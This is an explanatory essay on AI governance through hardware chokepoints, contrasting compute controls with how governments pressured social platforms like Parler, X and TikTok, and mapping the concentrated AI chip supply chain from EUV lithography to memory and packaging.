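# Hardware chokepoints in AI governance, and why social media had none

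## What is a hardware chokepoint, and what can a regulator do with one?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform, so whoever controls it can deny the product to others. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computer chips whose production has several such steps, and on data centers large enough to show up in satellite images. A government that controls the chips, the machines that make them or the data centers that hold them has some power over AI, and that power is the hardware lever. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for using it, with many reservations, and later writers use the paper's terms.

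### What the chips are for

To train an AI model, developers run a program that adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or "weights", until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. Developers do this arithmetic on AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for it, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (from "floating-point operation"), and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. "Compute" means computing power, either a stock of chips or the number of operations a task uses.

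A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. Training one takes far more arithmetic than a single chip could do in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume it reaches 30% of that rate in practice. At that rate, the training run would take one H100 more than 50,000 years, or 200,000 of them a little over three months.

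So developers gather hundreds of thousands of chips. The top site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle; Amazon owns it and the AI company Anthropic uses it. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego draws on average.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or code

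An AI model has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model) and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of the three to govern. They also rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on every property, based on judgment rather than measurement. They usually rate data and algorithms as having a property to a lesser degree than compute, not as lacking it entirely.

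| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because tens of thousands of accelerators need a building the size of several football fields, a large power connection, heavy cooling and many permits. Epoch AI finds data centers through satellite images, permit documents and company announcements, and often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. It believes about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Data sets and training algorithms are files, so they leave no such physical traces. However, an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images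 don't show which programs run in a building.

A resource is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can refuse to rent it out or unplug it, and while one customer uses its capacity, nobody else can. Data and algorithms are less excludable. Their owners can keep them secret, but once they are published or stolen, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the owner can only sue. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

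Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips, and each chip's specification gives its operations per second, its memory, and the speed of its links to other chips. A law can therefore set a numerical threshold, as the European Union's AI Act does by placing extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data sets have sizes too, but a model can learn very different things from two data sets of equal size, and algorithms have no natural unit of measurement.

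Sastry and colleagues go further and call computing power easy to verify, which seems too strong. A regulator can easily count the chips in a building, but counting the operations that went into a particular model is harder because the developer holds the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

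The last property, concentrated supply, is the chokepoint in the strict sense. One company in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only one Dutch company builds. Nothing comparable exists for data, which comes from countless writers, photographers and programmers, or for algorithms, which researchers in many countries publish. Concentration strengthens the other properties because officials can count chips as they leave a handful of factories, and a buyer whom the main suppliers refuse has few alternatives. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since the Dutch machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Concentration could still change over time, whereas chips will always be physical objects. It has lasted so far, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, still describes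 the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

Supporters of regulating AI through chips often compare them with nuclear materials. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, points out that nations slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, and argues that a handful of countries could do the same with chips. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in a passage that Sastry and colleagues quote, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that inspectors can count warheads, while the main advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. The equipment for training is physical, but the model it produces is a file. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte according to Barnett, small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive.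 Unlike a bomb, which contains its uranium, a finished model does not contain the chips that trained it, so whoever copies the file gets the benefit of that computing without owning the chips.

### Three uses of compute

Sastry and colleagues sort what a regulator can do with compute under three headings: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Until 2023, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. An executive order in October 2023 told companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. As Ansari notes, a new order revoked it in January 2025.

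Allocation means influencing who gets computing power. A government can deny access to it, as the US does with export controls on chips, or provide it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, a US pilot program through which the government could offer publicly owned computing to researchers working on climate, health or defenses against the misuse of AI.

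Enforcement means making people follow the rules. For example, a regulator could require chips that exchange data at full speed with only a small number of other chips. Buyers could still use them for many purposes, but could not efficiently link thousands together to train a frontier model. No such chips existed when the paper was written, and it describes all methods that use the hardware itself to block forbidden uses as highly speculative.

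For most products, the law bans harmful uses or makes the manufacturer pay for damage, rather than controlling the ingredients. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but give two reasons why they would not be enough for the worst risks. First, people can run copies of a model on little hardware, so regulators will miss many of them. Second, a single use can do disproportionate harm, because someone who gets one workable design for a pathogen can pass it on to thousands of others. Controls on computing apply earlier, before the model exists. Sastry and colleagues admit that this makes the controls blunt, and would keep them for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards.

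### The limits that the authors state

Sastry and colleagues devote much of their report to what could go wrong. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations developers need to reach a given level of ability, and better chips make each operation cheaper. A restriction on large amounts of compute therefore becomes less effective over time at limiting any fixed ability. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable model will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, so a regulator will still be able to restrict its few developers. This helps a government that cares about who is ahead, but is much less useful to one worried about a specific ability, such as designing pathogens, which gets cheaper every year no matter who leads.

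Some models need little computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of the number for a model like GPT-4. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model trained with that little computing would also catch many harmless ones. People can also modify a trained model cheaply. One team used $200 and a single GPU to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tested for safety and then released for download.

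Denial also gives its targets reasons to get around it. They can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, combine larger numbers of weaker ones and, given enough time, build their own supply chain. The paper reports the first signs of this in China's response to US export controls.

Regulating AI through computing hardware can also cause harm, through misuse or carelessness. Monitoring computing can expose private data and trade secrets, and central control over a resource the whole economy needs invites abuse by officials and by companies with influence over them. The report passes on the objection that licenses for large-scale computing could shut out competitors, which deserves some weight because several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues disclose this in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers, and call suspicion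 about it healthy.

### The comparison with social media

A company starting a social platform needed code, users and servers. Its programmers could write the code, and the servers were ordinary machines on open sale. A government trying to deny it equipment would have had to restrict the same machines that banks, shops and hospitals used. A frontier AI developer needs code and ordinary servers too, but it also needs huge numbers of accelerators, which are a tiny and distinct part of the chip market. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government can restrict those chips and leave nearly all other computing alone.

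If that is right, hardware gives regulators a means of governing AI that they lacked with social media. But whether hardware makes AI governable is three separate questions, and their answers can differ.

One question is whether a chokepoint exists, meaning a necessary step that depends on so few suppliers that someone could block it. The answer depends on the state of the industry, and it can change when a new supplier appears or when developers learn to make do with less hardware.

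It also matters who holds the chokepoint. Scharre counts only four places that matter for making the most advanced chips: Taiwan, where the factories are, and Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which supply critical technology. A regulator in Nairobi or Brasília may worry just as much about AI but have no say over where the chips go. Writers on the subject tend to speak of "policymakers" in general, which obscures this difference. Companies have some control too. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues compare the power of the firms that make and rent out chips to the power that social media companies have over what people say on their platforms.

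How much a regulator can limit a harm by controlling chips depends on how many chips the harm requires. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. Control over chips therefore affects training, and also any service with a mass audience, since a chatbot with a hundred million users needs whole data centers to answer them. It has little effect on a small group of people who have downloaded a finished model and run it on one rented machine.

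## What could governments cut off when they wanted to control a social platform?

In the 2000s and 2010s, two American companies, Intel and AMD, made nearly all the processors in the world's ordinary servers, including those that ran social media. This was a chokepoint, and the US government used it in 2015 when it refused to let Intel supply Xeon server processors to several Chinese supercomputing centers. That was feasible because a leading supercomputer needed tens of thousands of processors, and everyone knew who was building one. A new social platform needed only a handful of servers, which it could buy secondhand or rent by the month. Because these were ordinary machines, the seller couldn't tell which ones would run a social network.

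Social media therefore did have physical chokepoints, but a government could not close them to platforms without also closing them to others.

### What the platforms ran on

The big internet companies chose cheap, ordinary machines. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes how Google ran its search engine on more than 15,000 commodity PCs. Such machines often break down, so Google wrote software that kept the service reliable when they did. This cost far less than buying a smaller number of dependable servers. In a talk reported by eWeek, Hölzle said of the PCs that "you can buy them anywhere".

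Social networks grew in the same way as Google's search engine. According to a history of its infrastructure by Meta (2025), Facebook's parent company, the site began on free software, with a separate database for each university. As the site expanded, the company bought cheap, unreliable processors, memory and disks, and wrote software to work around their failures. If one machine failed to serve a web page, another could serve it.

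In 2011 Facebook put the specifications for its servers, power supplies and racks online for anyone to use, along with its data center's electrical layout. A team that started with three people had spent two years designing the hardware for the company's first data center of its own, in Prineville, Oregon. Facebook's *Building Efficient Data Centers with the Open Compute Project* (2011) reports that the site used 38% less energy than existing facilities for the same work and cost 24% less. Facebook's *Inside the Open Compute Project Server* (2011) describes two versions of the main circuit board, one for AMD processors and one for Intel's. According to *To boost innovation, Facebook opens server designs* (Ortutay and Metz, 2011), the company said it wanted to help others build startups and hoped to benefit from their improvements in return. Facebook could share the designs without giving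 up its advantage over rivals because that advantage lay in its users.

A messaging service could get by with much less. High Scalability's *How WhatsApp Grew to Nearly 500 Million Users*, a summary of a talk by one of WhatsApp's engineers, reports that the service had 465 million monthly users in early 2014. It ran on about 550 servers plus spares, or one server for every 845,000 users. WhatsApp rented the servers, which had standard Intel processors, from a hosting company. About 150 of them handled chat connections, each serving around a million phones at once. About ten engineers looked after the core software. WhatsApp is a favorable example because it stored messages only until delivery and had no feed to rank. A site that stores everyone's photos for years needs many more disks, but disks are even easier to buy than processors.

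Starting a network is still cheap. Bluesky, a competitor of X (formerly Twitter), relies on "relays", which collect new posts from all the servers in its network and pass them on as a single stream. Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold set one up on a small rented server, and noted that hobbyists had already done it on Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers (bnewbold.net, 2025, *A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month*). A relay is only one component, and the company's full service needs much more. Even so, when Bluesky gained a million users a day for several days in November 2024, about six backend engineers kept it online on the company's own machines by working more than sixteen hours a day for eleven days (Volpert, 2025, *Maturing Your Data Architecture in a Week*).

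### Recommendation systems now use AI chips

Large platforms have come to depend on the same kind of chips as AI developers. This began in the late 2010s, when short videos became popular. Until then, Facebook had mostly ranked posts that a user's friends had interacted with, and most people have a few hundred friends. A short-video platform has to choose for each viewer from everything anyone has uploaded. Meta says it uses one model to turn each video into a list of numbers, so that similar videos get similar lists, and another that uses a person's clicks to predict which video they will want next. Both involve the kind of arithmetic that AI accelerators do well, and Meta built its first clusters of about 4,000 GPUs to train such models.

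The models have since grown. Meta (2026) describes one that picks advertisements on Instagram and has about a trillion parameters, as many as a large language model. It has to respond in about a tenth of a second, and no single GPU has enough memory for it, so Meta splits it across several. Meta also designs its own accelerators, which it uses mainly for advertising, but it depends on outside factories to make them.

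A government that controls accelerators could therefore hurt a large platform today, which was not true in 2010, but how badly is hard to say. Meta reports that, among the users it targeted, the new model raised ad clicks by 5% and conversions (purchases and other actions that follow from an ad) by 3%. If the earlier system also ran on accelerators, as seems likely, these figures understate what the company would lose without any. The number of chips is more informative. In 2022, Meta's training jobs tended to use 128 GPUs each. It later emptied five data center buildings to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 to train language models. Export controls can make that many chips very hard to get, though a determined buyer can still rent 128 or obtain them through a middleman.

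A platform without accelerators could still show people posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, as many platforms did for years, though it would probably lose users to TikTok and Instagram. The old claim that social media has no hardware chokepoint therefore still holds for building a platform, but it has become weaker for building one that can compete with the largest.

### Broadcasting had a physical limit

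By contrast, governments could control radio and television through broadcast licenses. Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so only a few can operate in any one place. In the United States, the interference became so bad that Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which let the government decide who could broadcast. Other countries introduced licenses too. Spectrum is a natural resource rather than a step in a supply chain, but it gave governments much the same power as a chokepoint because they could refuse a license before a station went on air. Every state had this power over its own territory, whereas only a few states have a say over AI chips.

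Governments could also attach conditions to a license. In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who asked for free airtime to reply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ordered the station to give it to him. The station argued that this violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. The dispute raised the question of why a broadcaster could be forced to air a reply when no one could force a newspaper to print one.

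In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to a broadcast license because frequencies are scarce. If 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away. The Court pointed out that the government could have made several speakers share each frequency, each with part of the day. Instead, it had taken the milder course of giving one company the whole frequency and requiring it to let others speak at certain times. License holders had no better claim to the airwaves than those who had been refused, and the rights of viewers and listeners came first. Because licenses lasted three years at most, the FCC could also review a station's conduct before renewing its license.

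Some broadcasters avoided licensing by transmitting from sea. From 1964, Radio Caroline broadcast pop music to Britain from a ship outside territorial waters. The station had no license to revoke, so in 1967 Parliament made it a crime for British people to supply such ships or advertise on them.

Congress also tried to regulate speech on the internet. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 threatened up to two years in prison for sending "indecent" material to anyone under 18. The government defended the law partly by citing cases about broadcasting, but the Supreme Court rejected the comparison and struck down the main provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Earlier rulings had allowed more regulation of broadcasting because of its long history of government supervision, the scarcity of frequencies, and the way programs enter the home uninvited. The Court found that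 none of these applied to the internet. It wrote that the internet, which offers almost unlimited room at low cost, "can hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity" (opinion excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington). The Court therefore gave online speech the full protection of the First Amendment.

This made it much harder for the US government to control what appeared on a website, but it did not rule out all regulation of the internet. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with only part of the ruling, wrote that programmers could build barriers that checked who was entering a site, and she expected laws to become possible once such checks were common. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain sites with sexual content to verify their visitors' ages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*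 (2025) explains that the Court used a less strict test than it had applied to a federal law in 2004.

### Cutting the connection to users

Governments had no equipment or license to withhold from a social platform, so they put pressure on the companies and people that connected it with its users. They started with internet providers, which carry all of a user's traffic. A provider can refuse to look up the numerical address for a site's name, or drop any traffic sent to that address. It can also inspect the start of each connection, where the site's name often appears, and cut off connections to banned sites. Users can get around these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic encrypted through a server abroad, so the provider sees only a connection to the VPN. A government can block VPNs too, as China does on a large scale, but businesses rely on them, and new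 ones keep appearing.

The platform can also move. Pavel Durov, who founded Russia's largest social network, left the country in 2014 after losing control of the company, and then ran the messaging service Telegram from abroad. When Russia ordered providers to block Telegram in April 2018, Telegram shifted its traffic among addresses at Amazon and Google. The Russian regulator blocked millions of those addresses, which broke unrelated shops and services. Telegram mostly kept working, and Russia gave up the block in June 2020.

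App stores are a more concentrated point of control. Nearly all smartphones outside China get their software from Apple or Google, so these two companies can keep an app off most phones. Removing an app stops new downloads and updates, but installed copies keep working until they become outdated, and people can usually open the website in a browser. Android users can also install an app from a file, which is much harder on an iPhone.

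Hosting companies rent servers to platforms and can shut those servers off within hours. A platform protects itself by moving to another host or buying its own machines, which takes days or weeks with advance planning and longer without it.

Fines work differently, because they give the platform itself a reason to comply. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and in December 2025 the European Commission used the law to fine X €120 million. A company that refuses to pay a fine risks losing access to the market. It can ignore both the fine and that risk if it has no money or advertisers in the country and no plans to do business there.

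An employee's arrest is harder to ignore. In 2021, Russia passed a law requiring large foreign platforms to open local offices. That September, shortly before a parliamentary election, officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google unless the companies removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Both removed it. A company can protect itself from such threats by keeping no staff in the country, but its executives can still be arrested when they travel. French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. The next month, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

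A government can also shut down the whole internet. Egypt did so in January 2011, during protests that people had partly organized on Facebook. Its main providers withdrew the routing information that other networks needed to reach them, and most of the country was offline for five days. Some Egyptians got online by dialing foreign modems over ordinary telephone lines. President Mubarak resigned nine days after service returned. A shutdown works better than any block of a single site, but it disrupts businesses and hospitals as much as protesters, so few governments can keep one up for long.

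### Parler, 2021

Parler was a small social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Google and Apple removed it from their app stores, on January 8 and 9 respectively. Amazon, which hosted Parler, took the site offline on the night of January 10. All three companies said Parler had failed to deal with posts encouraging violence. Parler sued Amazon, and on January 21 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service.

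On February 15, 2021, Parler came back on servers rented from a much smaller company. Replacing its host had taken about five weeks, even though many suppliers did not want it as a customer. Getting back into the app stores took longer. Apple let Parler return that spring, after Parler promised stricter moderation, but Google did not until September 2022. By then much of its audience had gone elsewhere. A new owner closed the site in April 2023, though it later reopened.

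No government ordered any of this, and an American official who tried would probably have lost in court under the First Amendment. The episode shows how much these companies could do together if they chose to.

### Brazil and X, 2024

In Brazil, Supreme Federal Court justice Alexandre de Moraes used nearly every available method at once. He had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law requires such foreign companies to have one. On August 30 Moraes ordered the country's internet providers to block X, and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but suspended that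 part of the order within hours.

Brazil has thousands of internet providers, and one of them was Starlink, the satellite service of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls along with X. Moraes had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts to cover X's unpaid fines. Starlink first refused to block X, then complied. On September 18, X worked again for many Brazilians because it had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, which serves many other websites from the same IP addresses. Providers could not block those addresses without also blocking the other sites. X said it had not intended to restore service. Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from the rest, and the block resumed.

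X then appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid a little over $5 million in fines. Moraes lifted the ban on October 8, thirty-nine days after imposing it. X complied only partly because of the technical block. It had some 20 million users in Brazil and was losing them to competitors such as Bluesky. A country that was smaller or mattered less to X might have waited much longer for it to comply.

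### TikTok in the United States, 2024–2026

American officials worried that China could use TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. Courts blocked a 2020 attempt to restrict the app by executive order. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation or lose access to the country.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the law prohibited app stores and internet hosting services from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok. Using the app remained legal. Companies that violated the prohibition faced civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. With 170 million users, the total could have reached $850 billion, which was enough to make Apple, Google and the hosting company Oracle obey without inspections.

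TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech. The Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, two days before it took effect, by a vote of 9–0 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The justices relied on the danger of China gaining access to Americans' data. They did not use the scarcity argument that had justified regulating radio.

On the evening of January 18 TikTok shut itself off for American users, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Service returned within a day, and Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), a law firm's commentary, remarked on how short the outage was. Trump, who was about to take office, had promised not to enforce the law, and on January 20 he ordered a delay of 75 days. Apple and Google still waited until February, when they had written assurances from the Justice Department, to offer the app again.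 The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress, but Trump kept extending the deadline, for about a year in all.

The dispute ended on January 22, 2026, when a joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would still treat the app as foreign-controlled. China also had leverage, because any sale had to comply with its export rules, which cover recommendation algorithms.

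The law succeeded in changing who owns TikTok in the United States. But it worked by threatening ByteDance with the loss of its American users, and for a year its enforcement depended on a president who preferred to negotiate. ByteDance continued to run TikTok in most of the rest of the world, where the app has several times as many users.

The same limit applied to X in Brazil and Telegram in Russia. Each government could disrupt an existing platform's connection to people on its own territory, and sometimes that was enough to make the owner give way. A platform's home government could also close the company or jail its founders. None of these measures could stop others from building a new platform elsewhere with the same ordinary servers. China has blocked Facebook since 2009 with the most elaborate filtering system in the world, yet Meta now counts more than 3.4 billion users of its products.

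## Where is the AI hardware supply chain narrow, and who controls each narrow point?

AI accelerators, unlike ordinary servers, come from a supply chain that a few companies could stop. For example, Nvidia designs the B300, a leading accelerator released in 2025, in the United States with American software. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the B300's logic chips, which do the arithmetic, on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Most of the memory comes from South Korean companies. The finished accelerator goes into a server, which then goes to a data center that may be on another continent.

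Some steps in the AI hardware supply chain have only one capable supplier, while others have dozens. The power a government gets from control over a step also depends on how fast a customer denied supply could find or build a substitute.

### Design

The B300 has 208 billion transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. It positions the transistors, routes the wires between them and checks that the chip will work before a factory starts the months-long process of making it. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each step of the supply chain and put the top three EDA firms at 74% of the market. Customers find it hard to switch because the software has to work with their circuit libraries, their engineers' skills and the factory's exact specifications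 (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA has a German parent but is headquartered in Oregon, so the US government has authority over all three.

Nvidia dominates accelerator design, with about 86% of the market according to analysts' estimates that Akimitsu collected. Part of its advantage is CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write code for its chips. A developer who moves to another company's chips has to adapt and retest that code. AMD is Nvidia's main rival on the open market, while Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. All four companies are American, and US law lets officials control exports of commercial as well as military goods, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

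### EUV lithography

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. A machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness.

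ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography machines. Nikon and Canon used to lead the lithography market, but both gave up on EUV. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, reports that one machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML can expand production. It sold 86 new lithography systems in the second quarter of 2026, up from 67 in the first, although these headline totals don't separate EUV machines from simpler ones (ASML, 2026). The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines, and the US government also has a say, partly because ASML builds the light source in California.

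Older machines are a partial substitute, because a factory can use them to print fine features by exposing each layer several times. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes its best chips this way, though Sastry and colleagues note that the method is significantly less efficient.

### Fabrication

Besides printing, a logic chip factory deposits, etches and polishes dozens of layers in more than a thousand steps, and a small error in any step can ruin the chip. So even a company with the right machines needs years of practice before enough of its chips work. Fabrication happens about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, according to Epoch AI, so a cutoff at this stage would take about four months to reach customers.

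Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, which is the most relevant of the available figures for AI. Other estimates of TSMC's share are lower because they cover broader markets. Counterpoint Research gives it 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%. Foundries make chips for other companies, including cheap chips for cars and washing machines. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share for the year to be only 44%, using a definition that also includes packaging firms and companies that make their own chips. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona.

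Taiwan's government has direct authority over most of the world's AI chips because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The factories are also few enough to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories necessary for making the chips.

TSMC has competitors. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung put 2-nanometer chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. ("2-nanometer" names a generation of manufacturing technology, not a measurement.) But these chips were the companies' own laptop and phone processors, and customers have not moved to Intel or Samsung in large numbers. Counterpoint says Samsung still has to raise the proportion of its 2-nanometer chips that work. Samsung's share of the foundry market fell in the third quarter, while TSMC's rose.

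### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator can only calculate as fast as it receives numbers from memory, and ordinary memory is too slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around this by stacking chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon. The B300 has eight stacks totaling 288 gigabytes. Each stack has twelve layers, and one faulty layer can spoil the stack.

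Only three companies make HBM in large quantities. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may have taken the lead since then. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The estimate is approximate because Bernstein based it on export statistics for the Korean regions where the two companies have their plants. Despite its experience, SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, and shipped it late.

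This competition helps Nvidia but hardly changes the power of governments. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and their combined share rose from 79% to 83% in the year the market leader's share fell.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Supply has been slow to respond even to customers with plenty of money. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, reporting Counterpoint's figures). Nearly all of the revenue growth came from higher prices.

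AI is the main cause of the memory shortage. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that North American cloud companies kept ordering server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply contracts. The shortage has spread well beyond HBM. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same Counterpoint study, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary memory grew much faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with other software and so need more ordinary processors alongside the accelerators. AI data centers used to have four GPUs for each ordinary processor and now have two.

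The memory shortage will probably last at least another year. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. As a seller, Team Group has some interest in persuading customers to buy early. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with the research firm TrendForce's forecast that total shipments will grow, but the sources may mean the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

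Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that some customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. In such a market, a government's ban on sales to one country costs its own suppliers little, because other buyers will buy whatever is available.

### Advanced packaging

The logic chips and memory must then be packaged together. TSMC does this with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC has about 90% of this market too, according to the TrendForce estimate that Akimitsu uses. Other companies, such as Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor, also do advanced packaging, and competitors take some of the orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill.

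Packaging was the bottleneck in accelerator production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the dominant supplier, then expanded quickly. Based on Epoch AI's figures, its monthly packaging capacity appears to have grown nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. The shortage eased because of TSMC's expansion rather than customers finding another supplier.

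Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into products such as phones and laptops. A government that restricts HBM or CoWoS packaging therefore affects almost nothing except AI, while one that restricts all advanced fabrication also affects those consumer products.

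### Servers and data centers

Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers. Many firms have the skill to do this. The work is spread across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico, and the number of components makes it harder to trace than chipmaking, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). If an assembler refused an order, the customer could probably find another assembler within months.

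Ownership of the finished machines is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But anyone with enough money, chips and electricity can build another data center. Electricity is often the hardest of these to get. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid, according to figures Akimitsu cites. The government of the country where a data center stands has the most direct authority over it.

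### High market share is not enough

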